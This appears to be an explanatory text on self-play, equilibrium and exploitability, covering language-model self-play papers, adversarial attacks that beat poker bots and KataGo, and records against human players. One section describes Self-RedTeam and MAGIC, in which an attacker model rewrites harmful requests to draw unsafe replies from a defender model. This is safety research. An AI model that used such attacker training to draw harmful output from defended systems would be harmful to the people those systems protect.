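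In a two-player zero-sum game, if separately trained agents play each other and their average result differs from the value of the game, at least one run is not at equilibrium. This is because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. If the agents from one run beat those from another by 0.1 points a game, averaged over both seats, the losing run has an exploitability of at least 0.1. An even result is much weaker evidence of equilibrium, because two rock-paper-scissors agents that always play rock also tie every game.

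## Self-play with language models

In most of the games discussed so far, an agent chooses from a fixed list of moves. A language model's move is a piece of text, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless train language models by self-play and describe a Nash equilibrium as the goal or the result.

Some methods use one model for both roles. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game against itself, with a prompt specifying its seat. The reward came at the end of each game and was based on the game's rules, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss.

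Other games need a judge. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between an attacker, which rewrites requests from a dataset, and a defender, which answers them. A separate classifier labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or not. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models in a similar game, training one while the other stays frozen and switching every 15 steps.

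*DUEL*, by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), starts with two copies of the same vision-language model. One copy writes a true statement about an image and a slightly altered false one, and the other judges each statement. Nobody checks whether the statements are true or false as requested, so the first copy wins if it writes a false statement when asked for a true one and the second copy correctly rejects it. An equilibrium of this game therefore need not include an accurate judge of images. The paper proves that a mixed equilibrium exists under standard conditions, but this doesn't show that self-play reaches it, since rock-paper-scissors also has a mixed equilibrium and plain self-play cycles there.

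### Group-normalised updates

Many of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something close to it. The model writes a group of G replies to the same prompt, and each reply i receives a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If one of four replies wins and three lose, the rewards are 1, -1, -1 and -1. Their mean is -0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.87, so the winning reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each losing reply has an advantage of -0.58.

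GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and it can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, similar to the one in regularised self-play. MAGIC sets this penalty to zero. Self-RedTeam uses a related algorithm, Re++, and keeps the penalty, which can shift where training settles away from equilibrium.

If all the replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in games of open conversation in *Breaking the Impasse*. When they trained a model on a negotiation game, its training reward and the length of its games rose, but its win rate against a fixed outside model fell. Nearly all self-play games had started to end the same way, so the outcomes matched what was expected and the updates vanished. Two copies of a model that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors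 would also stop learning, because every game ties.

The remedy detects when outcomes have become uniform, then gives less credit to the usual outcome and more to rare ones. In the negotiation game, it produced an average win rate of 32 percent against three outside models, compared with 17 percent for SPIRAL's method. In tic-tac-toe, however, perfect play always ends in a draw, so the same rule would push a model away from equilibrium.

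### When one output plays both roles

A badly designed self-play reward can completely remove the learning signal. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* for a zero-sum game in which each output of a shared model counts twice, once for each player.

Suppose the model writes outputs y_1 to y_G. Output y_k earns r_k in the first player's role and −r_k in the second player's, and all 2G rewards go into one normalisation group.

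1. The mean of the group is zero, because every r_k comes with a −r_k.
2. The standard deviation is σ = √(Σ r_k² / G). If σ is zero, every reward is zero and there is nothing to learn.
3. Otherwise, the advantages of y_k in the two roles are r_k/σ and −r_k/σ.
4. Write ∇log π(y_k) for the change in the weights that makes y_k more likely. The total contribution of y_k to the update is

(r_k/σ) ∇log π(y_k) − (r_k/σ) ∇log π(y_k) = 0

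The sum is exactly zero for every batch, so more samples don't help. The proof leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference, but that penalty carries no information about the game. If the reference is the starting model, the penalty also has no effect at the start, so the weights never move.

The cancellation disappears if each role generates its own output. If one copy of the model plays paper and another plays rock, the update makes paper more likely and rock less likely. Two separate networks also avoid the cancellation, because each receives only its own half of the signal.

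Nie and colleagues also exempt "asymmetric normalization groups" from the theorem, but normalising each role separately doesn't help if both roles score the same outputs. If r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the r_k, the advantages are (r_k − r̄)/s in the first role and −(r_k − r̄)/s in the second, so they still cancel.

Separate normalisation solves a different problem, which is that one seat may be better than the other. SPIRAL's role-conditioned advantage estimation keeps a running average b of the results for each game and seat, and uses

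A = R − b

where R is the result of the game. Suppose the first seat wins 70 percent of games and loses the rest. Its average is 0.4, so a win there has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss -1.4. In the second seat a win has an advantage of 1.4 and a loss -0.6. The model gets less credit for wins that come from the seat. A single average for both seats would also give the right update on average, but a noisier one. Liu and colleagues report that without separate averages, SPIRAL's models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

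Self-RedTeam also normalises advantages separately for the attacker and the defender, which its developers found critical for training one model on opposite rewards. Wen and colleagues still object that opposing objectives produce conflicting gradients in a shared model. This conflict may make learning harder, but it does not produce the exact cancellation described above, because Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender write different texts.

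### What the safety theorems assume

The papers on Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both prove that the defender is safe if training reaches equilibrium. A reward model scores each pair of prompt and reply, the defender is trained to get a high score, and a score of at least 0 counts as safe.

The Self-RedTeam theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. Its conclusion then follows from the minimax guarantee. Let v be the defender's average score at a Nash equilibrium. The defender could refuse every prompt and score 0, so v is at least 0. If some prompt gave the defender less than v on average, the attacker would switch to it. The defender therefore averages at least v, and so at least 0, on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

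Wen and colleagues point out that this covers only the average score. A defender could average 0 on a prompt by giving a harmful reply (scoring -1) half the time and a good reply (scoring 1) the other half. Their own theorem uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be a best response to every possible prompt. A best response uses only the highest-scoring replies. If every prompt has at least one safe reply, the highest-scoring replies are safe, so the defender always replies safely.

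This proof uses only the defender's half of the equilibrium condition. It shows that a defender who always finds the best reply is safe whenever a safe reply exists, a conclusion close to the proof's own assumption. Neither theorem shows that training produces such a defender.

"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful reply that the classifier misses counts as safe. In MAGIC, a harmless reply earns 1 and a harmful one -1, with 0.5 added for refusing correctly and subtracted otherwise. The sign of the score therefore always matches the classifier's harm label.

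Self-RedTeam's training rewards include terms that are not zero-sum, such as a bonus the attacker earns for keeping the intent of the original request. The attacker may then choose a prompt that earns the bonus over one that draws an unsafe reply, so a weakness could survive at equilibrium. An appendix to the paper addresses how these terms affect the theorem. The MAGIC theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the attacker's goals.

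### What the experiments measure

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium in Self-RedTeam, and Wen and colleagues say that computing one is generally intractable for large language models. Their experiments mainly measure how often the defender fails on benchmark prompts, how often it answers harmless requests, and how much general ability it keeps.

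These failure rates test whether a model is at equilibrium, because a defender at the equilibrium in the MAGIC theorem would never fail. On one benchmark of adversarially worded harmful requests, MAGIC cut the failure rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 70 to 20 percent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 58 to 8 percent. The remaining failures show that neither model was at equilibrium. A difference between judges can't explain them, because the classifier that supplied the training reward also judged these replies.

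Wen and colleagues nevertheless write that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. They base this on matches, using 320 requests, between attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training. Later attackers found it harder to improve against later defenders. But all the attackers came from the same run, and Wen and colleagues say that the attackers' exploration depends heavily on their initial training and capacity. An attacker that had stopped learning would produce the same pattern. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper can look unbeatable if the opponent never discovers scissors.

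Self-RedTeam's tests with attack methods not used in training are closer to a best-response test, because these methods adapt to the finished defender. One of them succeeded 18.5 percent of the time against the 7-billion-parameter model, down from 30.5 percent before training. The defender can still be beaten, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

The evidence that a learning attacker helps is mixed. In Self-RedTeam, a 14-billion-parameter model trained by self-play failed on 37 percent of adversarially worded requests, while a defender trained on fixed requests failed on 51 percent. Both models also had ordinary supervised training. In MAGIC, a 7-billion-parameter defender trained against a frozen attacker failed 13 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the full method, in which the attacker also learns. But on another benchmark, the defender trained against the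 frozen attacker answered only 81 percent of harmless requests, compared with 95 percent for the full method.

### Fine-tuning as a game against a reward function

In self-play fine-tuning, a model learns to prefer the answers in a dataset to its own answers from the previous round. As an earlier section mentioned, Li and colleagues analyse this as adversarial imitation, a game between the model and a reward function. Let π be the model's distribution of answers, π\* the expert's, and r a reward function. The reward player maximises and the model minimises

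J(π, r) = E_π\*[r] − E_π[r]

where each E is the average reward of answers drawn from that distribution. If the model copies the expert exactly, J is zero whatever the reward function. At equilibrium the model therefore imitates the expert, and "Nash" says nothing about how it would play against a strategic opponent.

Li and colleagues' bound on the duality gap of the two players' averages over K rounds is proportional to (D + B)R²/√K. Here R is the largest reward allowed, D limits how far the expert can be from the models considered, and B does the same for the reward functions. The guarantee needs a finite R, but the original method, SPIN, places no limit on its implicit reward, so they add a penalty that keeps rewards bounded. They also assume that the model can represent the expert's behaviour and the reward player can represent the true reward, which they say may not hold in practice.

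This guarantee covers the average of the models, but developers use the last one. Li and colleagues expect last-iterate convergence to need stronger assumptions and leave it to future work. Their main experiments run three rounds, which shrinks the bound by a factor of only about 1.7 compared with one round. For these experiments, they report accuracy on question-answering benchmarks, where one model's score on a science test rose from 55.1 percent after the first round to 57.1 percent after the third.

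### Direct tests on payoff tables

Nie and colleagues tested directly whether a language model can find an equilibrium. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model random payoff tables for two-player zero-sum games and asked for both players' probabilities. A program computed the exact duality gap of each answer, which counted as a success if the gap was less than a fifth of the range of payoffs. This standard is lenient. In rock-paper-scissors, it would accept 45 percent rock and 27.5 percent each of paper and scissors, which loses an average of 0.175 points a game to an opponent who always plays paper.

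The table shows the percentage of games with a successful answer. The model had four attempts at each game, and the program kept the best.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 34 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| All moves equally often | 18 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Move with the best worst case | 72 | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Model trained on a solver's answers | 100 | 97 | 61 | 32 |
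| Model trained with GRPO to reduce exploitability | 85 | 66 | 37 | 18 |

Before training, the model did well on famous games identified by name but worse overall than the rule of choosing the move with the best worst case. Knowing the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is therefore weak evidence that a model can work one out. Training used only 2×2 and 3×3 games, so the gains on larger games reflect some general skill. Without the choice among four attempts, success on 5×5 games falls to 33 percent for the model trained on solver answers and 21 percent for the one trained to reduce exploitability. Results from training to reduce exploitability also varied between runs, from 14 to 58 percent on 5×5 games with four attempts.

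The model trained on solver answers succeeded about 1 percent of the time on random 12×12 games. When Nie and colleagues made a 12×12 game by adding nine useless moves per player to a 3×3 game, the model succeeded 95 percent of the time, so the size of the table alone doesn't explain the failures.

None of these models learned by self-play. Nie and colleagues scored each proposed pair of strategies by its exploitability, partly to avoid the cancellation described above. The results show how well a model calculates an equilibrium when asked for one, but the model may play differently.

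Such a test is possible for some models trained by self-play. SPIRAL's training games include Kuhn poker, which has only 12 decision points. Researchers could have the model act many times at each point, estimate its action probabilities, and compute a best response to them. If the model remembers earlier rounds, they must also look for patterns across rounds, like those in the previous section's games of matching pennies. SPIRAL's main results are instead average scores on eight reasoning benchmarks, which rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent for one 4-billion-parameter model.

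The defender's exploitability cannot be calculated exactly for Self-RedTeam or MAGIC, because the attacker can send any text. Each successful attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable the defender is, but failed attacks give no upper bound.

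## Adversaries trained against finished agents

When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, researchers can still look for a strategy that beats a finished agent. They stop the agent's learning, then build or train an opponent against it. If this adversary wins w points a game on average, playing each side half the time, the agent's exploitability is at least w, because a best response would win at least as much. If the adversary loses, a better search might still find one that wins.

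If a win in Go is worth 1 and a loss −1, an adversary that wins a share p of its games against an agent shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 2p − 1. A win rate of 75 percent therefore gives a lower bound of 0.5. A win rate below 50 percent gives no useful bound, since a copy of the agent would already break even.

### Local best response in poker

In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 3 × 10^14 in the limit game that Cepheus essentially solved. The leading programs of 2016 computed an approximate equilibrium of a much smaller game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to a similar one in the smaller game.

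Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs with a method called local best response. The adversary needs to know the program's action probabilities for every hand it could hold, and plays as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with it, and rescales the results.
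3. For each action of its own, it calculates the average winnings if nobody bets again afterwards.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and the adversary would win 30 percent of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is worth 3 big blinds. If the adversary bets 10, the program folds 60 percent of the time, and the adversary beats 20 percent of the hands that stay in. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4, so the adversary bets. Because the adversary makes only legal plays, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

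In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) ran the same test on their own program and compared the results with these. The table shows the adversary's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with losses as negative numbers.

| Program | Adversary only folds or calls | Adds pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds | Adds 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
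| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 |
| Program without card grouping | -424 | -536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | -428 | -383 | -775 |

Each of the three competition programs lost more than 3 big blinds a hand in at least one setting, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, although the adversary won more from Slumbot. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the card grouping, because the adversary won nearly as much when it used only bet sizes that the programs had prepared for.

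The adversary's results also depend heavily on its settings. It won only 763 from Slumbot when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, but 3,763 when it waited until the last two rounds to use them. Because it looks only one action ahead, it bets too much too early, and Slumbot folds before the pot is worth winning.

A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, as the program without card grouping shows. It distinguishes every hand, but its strategy covers only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. When the adversary used only those actions, it lost 536 a hand, even though an exact best response limited to the same actions wins 90. When the adversary could bet other amounts, it won 2,403 a hand, because the program had to treat each of those bets as one its strategy covered.

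DeepStack avoids grouping its own cards and translating bets. At each decision it solves the next part of the game again with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, and a neural network estimates the value of the play after that part. Moravčík and colleagues prove that its exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the network's largest error, T is the number of iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. However, the program considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, and the guarantee therefore no longer holds.

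Local best response lost to DeepStack in every setting, including one aimed at the second betting round, where DeepStack relies most on its network. Schmid reports in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) that the adversary also lost when DeepStack considered fewer or more bet sizes. This is good evidence that DeepStack doesn't have the flaws that cost the competition programs 3 big blinds a hand, but it doesn't show that DeepStack is close to equilibrium. Moravčík and colleagues say that a more sophisticated search might still find weaknesses.

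### Learned best responses

Local best response uses rules written for poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with reinforcement learning, so the method works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. Because the opponent is frozen, the adversary faces a single-agent problem, as in PSRO. It trains a network and searches ahead like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, but uses the frozen agent's policy to predict the agent's moves. In card games, it also calculates how likely the agent is to hold each hand.

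Timbers and colleagues first tested the method in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Against agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the adversary found 93 percent of the exploitability in Leduc poker and 97 percent in Liar's Dice. A near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30 percent of what a best response would have won against the same Leduc agent, so even an excellent opponent can miss most of an agent's weakness.

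In no-limit hold'em with four betting options, the learned adversary found 99 percent of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, compared with 65 percent for local best response. Against a player who always calls, the learned adversary found 69 percent and local best response found 99 percent, because local best response assumes that nobody will bet again, which is true against this player.

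In chess, the learned adversary beat an agent that had trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 or more. It started with a random network and never won a game against these versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The versions were still far from perfect, since the finished agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The adversary therefore probably failed more because of how it was trained than because the agent was hard to exploit.

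In Go, the learned adversary beat the agent however much the agent searched, although more search made the exploit take longer to find. The win depended on a scoring rule: most Go software counts every stone left on the board, whereas people remove hopeless stones before counting. The agent passed while such stones were still on the board, when its network predicted a win with high confidence. It lost under the software's rule, but people would have scored the same board as a win for the agent.

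### An adversary for KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. One part of its network suggests moves and another estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search combines the two. The amount of search is usually measured in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They started with early, weaker versions of KataGo to avoid the problem that stopped the chess adversary. As the adversary began winning, they moved to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

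Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, an exploit similar to the one Timbers and colleagues found. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9 percent of games after 20 V100 GPU-days of training, 0.13 percent of KataGo's own training compute. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while it had useful moves left, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

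They repeated the attack on the patched version. The new adversary took 2,223 chip-days to train, about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, and found a different weakness. The table shows its results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used only 600 visits per move throughout. The last column assumes that it played each colour equally often.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
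|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last two rows are less certain because each is based on 50 games. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent, which is still above half. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

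**How the attack works.** In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary sets up a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of connected stones, then encloses and captures the ring. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture.

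The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Some researchers had argued that games like Go contain fewer such cycles as players get stronger. This cycle includes one of the strongest players in the world, although the adversary itself is weak.

### Other engines and a human attacker

The same adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs, without any training against them. These rates are far too low to bound exploitability, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and such a player should almost never beat either program. The adversary's search also kept predicting KataGo's moves, which often differed from its new opponents' moves.

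A person could adapt the attack better than the adversary could. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the research team ran on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically anyone, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

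### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The defence worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days against defended networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

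*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued this contest with later networks. The table gives the results of the cyclic attacks on each network. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the work, reported the 27 percent figure in its summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo network | KataGo's search | New attacker's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
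| May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% | no bound |
| May 2023 | 100,000 visits | 17.5% | no bound |
| December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% | 0.30 |
| December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% | no bound |
| May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% | 0.12 |

The rows with no bound still matter. Each attacker descends from a player that loses to amateurs, so its wins come from blunders by KataGo. A stronger player that used the same trick only when it had the chance might well win more than half the time, but nobody has measured this.

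The rates also don't reliably measure KataGo's progress, because each network faced a different attacker. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks on its predecessor, but it still lost more often at 65,536 visits, to an attacker that used a larger, oblong ring. Either the network was no safer or the new attacker was better, and the table doesn't show which.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to give up two stones in a spot where it would normally capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, enough search for KataGo to play better than people. It did worse when KataGo searched more.

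### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Training against one known attack can leave an agent vulnerable to others, so Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 search visits per move, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries.

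At 65,536 visits, the final KataGo still lost 42 percent of its games to the final adversary, whose total training compute was 26 percent of KataGo's. A separate adversary, which had never met the intermediate versions, used less than 5 percent of KataGo's compute and won 81 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The 4 percent result does not show that search had made KataGo safe, because the final adversary did far better against 16 times as much search.

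In earlier rounds too, three of the nine KataGo versions seemed hard to beat because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The final adversary beat all three, even when those versions searched deeply, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

The procedure resembles double oracle, but the responses are only approximate and a single network has to learn them all. Nine rounds were too few, and nobody knows how many would be enough. The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences, so most of the compute for further rounds would go to adversaries.

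### Changing the network

All the Go programs known to be vulnerable were probably built on convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

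The new transformer program reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78 percent of games to an adversary adapted to it. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the main cause of the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

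The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. In 2026, the developers added support for transformer networks, which are stronger for the same amount of computation. Greater strength did not protect earlier versions, and the vision transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness by itself. Only new attacks on the newer networks can show whether it does.

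### Why self-play missed the weakness

Self-play mostly corrects mistakes that a copy of the agent punishes. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe. When one copy builds such a ring, the other makes the same mistake and doesn't attack it. The ring usually survives, so the training data seem to confirm that rings are safe. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

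The error can also have almost no effect on average results in training. Suppose it changes a win into a loss in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting it would then improve the average result in self-play by only 0.00002 points a game, so training that improves average results against copies puts very little pressure on the agent to correct it. An adversary who can force the position where the error occurs wins every game, so exploitability is 1.

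The adversary reaches these positions by playing moves that would lose to a competent amateur. A KataGo copy that is trying to win rarely plays that way, so the positions are even rarer in self-play. The minimax guarantee also covers opponents who play strange or bad moves, so an equilibrium player must respond well to them. The convergence proofs for average play assume that learning covers every decision point, but a network trained by self-play visits only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 positions.

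Go players don't need to randomise, so the cycling that keeps players from settling on a mixture doesn't explain the problem here. Methods that add dedicated exploiters, such as the AlphaStar league, might do better because the exploiters earn rewards for finding such positions. Both groups of researchers suggest trying population methods and the method behind DeepNash, but they tested neither. The nine rounds of attack and defence show that adding exploiters is not always enough.

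### The objection that the adversary had special access

Wang and colleagues' adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, which ordinary opponents can't do during a game. This access is fair in a test for equilibrium, because an opponent gains nothing from knowing an exact Nash player's whole strategy. Freezing the agent is also fair, since an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to adapt.

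The practical risk depends on how much access an attacker has to the program. The adversary won far less often against programs whose networks it could not query. But Pelrine learned the attack from game records, and anyone who can download a program can study it before playing a similar one.

The adversary loses to amateurs, so it does not win by playing better Go. A large training budget could produce an adversary that does, but its wins would reveal no particular flaw in the agent it beat.

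### The objection that KataGo still beats everyone

KataGo remains stronger than people in ordinary games. In 2026 the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat it 2–1, apparently by ordinary play, but he started with a two-stone handicap. An expert who knows the cyclic attack, however, can beat some strong versions without a handicap. KataGo is therefore superhuman against opponents who play normally, but not necessarily against those who prepare specifically to beat it.

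Still, no program plays Go perfectly, so a perfect opponent would beat KataGo however it was trained. Exploitability is also a coarse measure in a game without hidden information. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also considering how much training an adversary needs.

By that standard, the defences have helped. The original cyclic adversary started from a random network and reached a 97 percent win rate at 4,096 visits after 2,223 chip-days. To reach 47 percent against the May 2023 network at the same search depth, Wang and colleagues had to start from that finished adversary and train it for half as long again. They think that training KataGo much more against such attacks could eventually make exploiting it take an impractical amount of compute. That would make an agent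 safer in practice, but we still wouldn't know how far it was from equilibrium.

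## Records against human players

Developers often present wins against strong human players as the main evidence that an agent plays well. Such a record can show that an agent is far from equilibrium, but not that it is close. KataGo's results against people, for example, did not reveal its vulnerability to the cyclic attack.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player that takes each side equally often never loses on average. A person who wins an average of w points a game against an agent, over enough games to rule out luck, therefore shows that its exploitability is at least w, just as a trained adversary would. An agent's winning record against people sets no upper limit on its exploitability, because it covers only the strategies those people tried. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, yet on average it beats a group of people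 who choose scissors more often than paper, while the equilibrium mixture only breaks even against them.

A winning record is more informative if the opponents were actively looking for weaknesses. They are most likely to do this when they have a reason to win, know that the program's strategy stays fixed, and play enough games to find a pattern and use it. If the strategy is fixed, a weakness found in an early game can still be exploited in later ones.

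### Poker

In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals over 20 days. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) reports that the players shared $200,000 based on their results. According to Communications of the ACM, Libratus won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands, a result significant at the 99.98 percent level.

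Poker needs long matches because luck has a large effect. An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, lost to four professionals in 2015 by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands. Schmid notes that even after 80,000 hands, this result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The significance level reported for Libratus implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per hundred hands. A player with a true advantage of 5 big blinds per hundred would still lose a match as long as Libratus's about one time in nine.

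The professionals had good conditions for finding weaknesses in Libratus. Noam Brown, who built the program with Tuomas Sandholm, recalls in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the professionals received a log of all its hands at the end of each day. Players normally see an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands.

But Libratus also changed during the match. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes a strategy computed in advance that covered only some bet sizes and was used mainly in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again in more detail. To avoid creating new weaknesses, the solver let a simulated opponent choose, for each hand it might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking its estimated payoff under the old one. Brown and Sandholm prove that if these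 estimates are off by at most Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the original only in those later parts of the game.

This guarantee doesn't repair the strategy for the early rounds. So each night, a supercomputer calculated responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and the original strategy lacked. Sandholm said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* that the supercomputer patched the three most important gaps each night. One of the professionals, Dong Kim, told TribLive in *how a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* that they were "one step behind Libratus every day", because each hole they thought they had found either wasn't one or was gone by the next day.

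The program was patched during the 20-day match, so the professionals did not play against one fixed strategy throughout. An exact equilibrium strategy would have needed no patches, and nobody knows how much the professionals could have won against the first day's version if it had stayed the same.

Brown and Sandholm's later program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Pluribus's method as a form of self-play combined with search. In its main test, in 2019, one copy played against five professionals for 10,000 hands over 12 days and won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands. This is strong evidence of skill but little evidence of equilibrium play. The minimax guarantee doesn't hold with six players, so even a losing record wouldn't have shown that Pluribus wasn't playing an equilibrium strategy.

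### StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaStar won its first ten games against two professional StarCraft II players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. They faced a different agent in each game, so a weakness they noticed in one might not have existed in the next. In a live exhibition in January 2019, Komincz beat a newer version that had to move the game's camera as a person does. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a small group of units, and the program kept pulling its army back to defend.

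Later that year, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's online ladder and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, placing it above 99.8 percent of ranked players. These games don't directly measure how exploitable it was.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Straka and colleagues note that it trained against both its current network and past copies, using hand-designed rewards. It lost two exhibition matches against professionals in 2018, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. In 7,257 games, 29 teams won a total of 42, so at least one team beat it more than once.

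After OpenAI's earlier one-against-one Dota bot defeated professionals, players found ways to beat it. One was to lead the bot's computer-controlled soldiers on a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. This takes little skill at ordinary play, and the professionals' losses had not shown that it would work.

### Stratego

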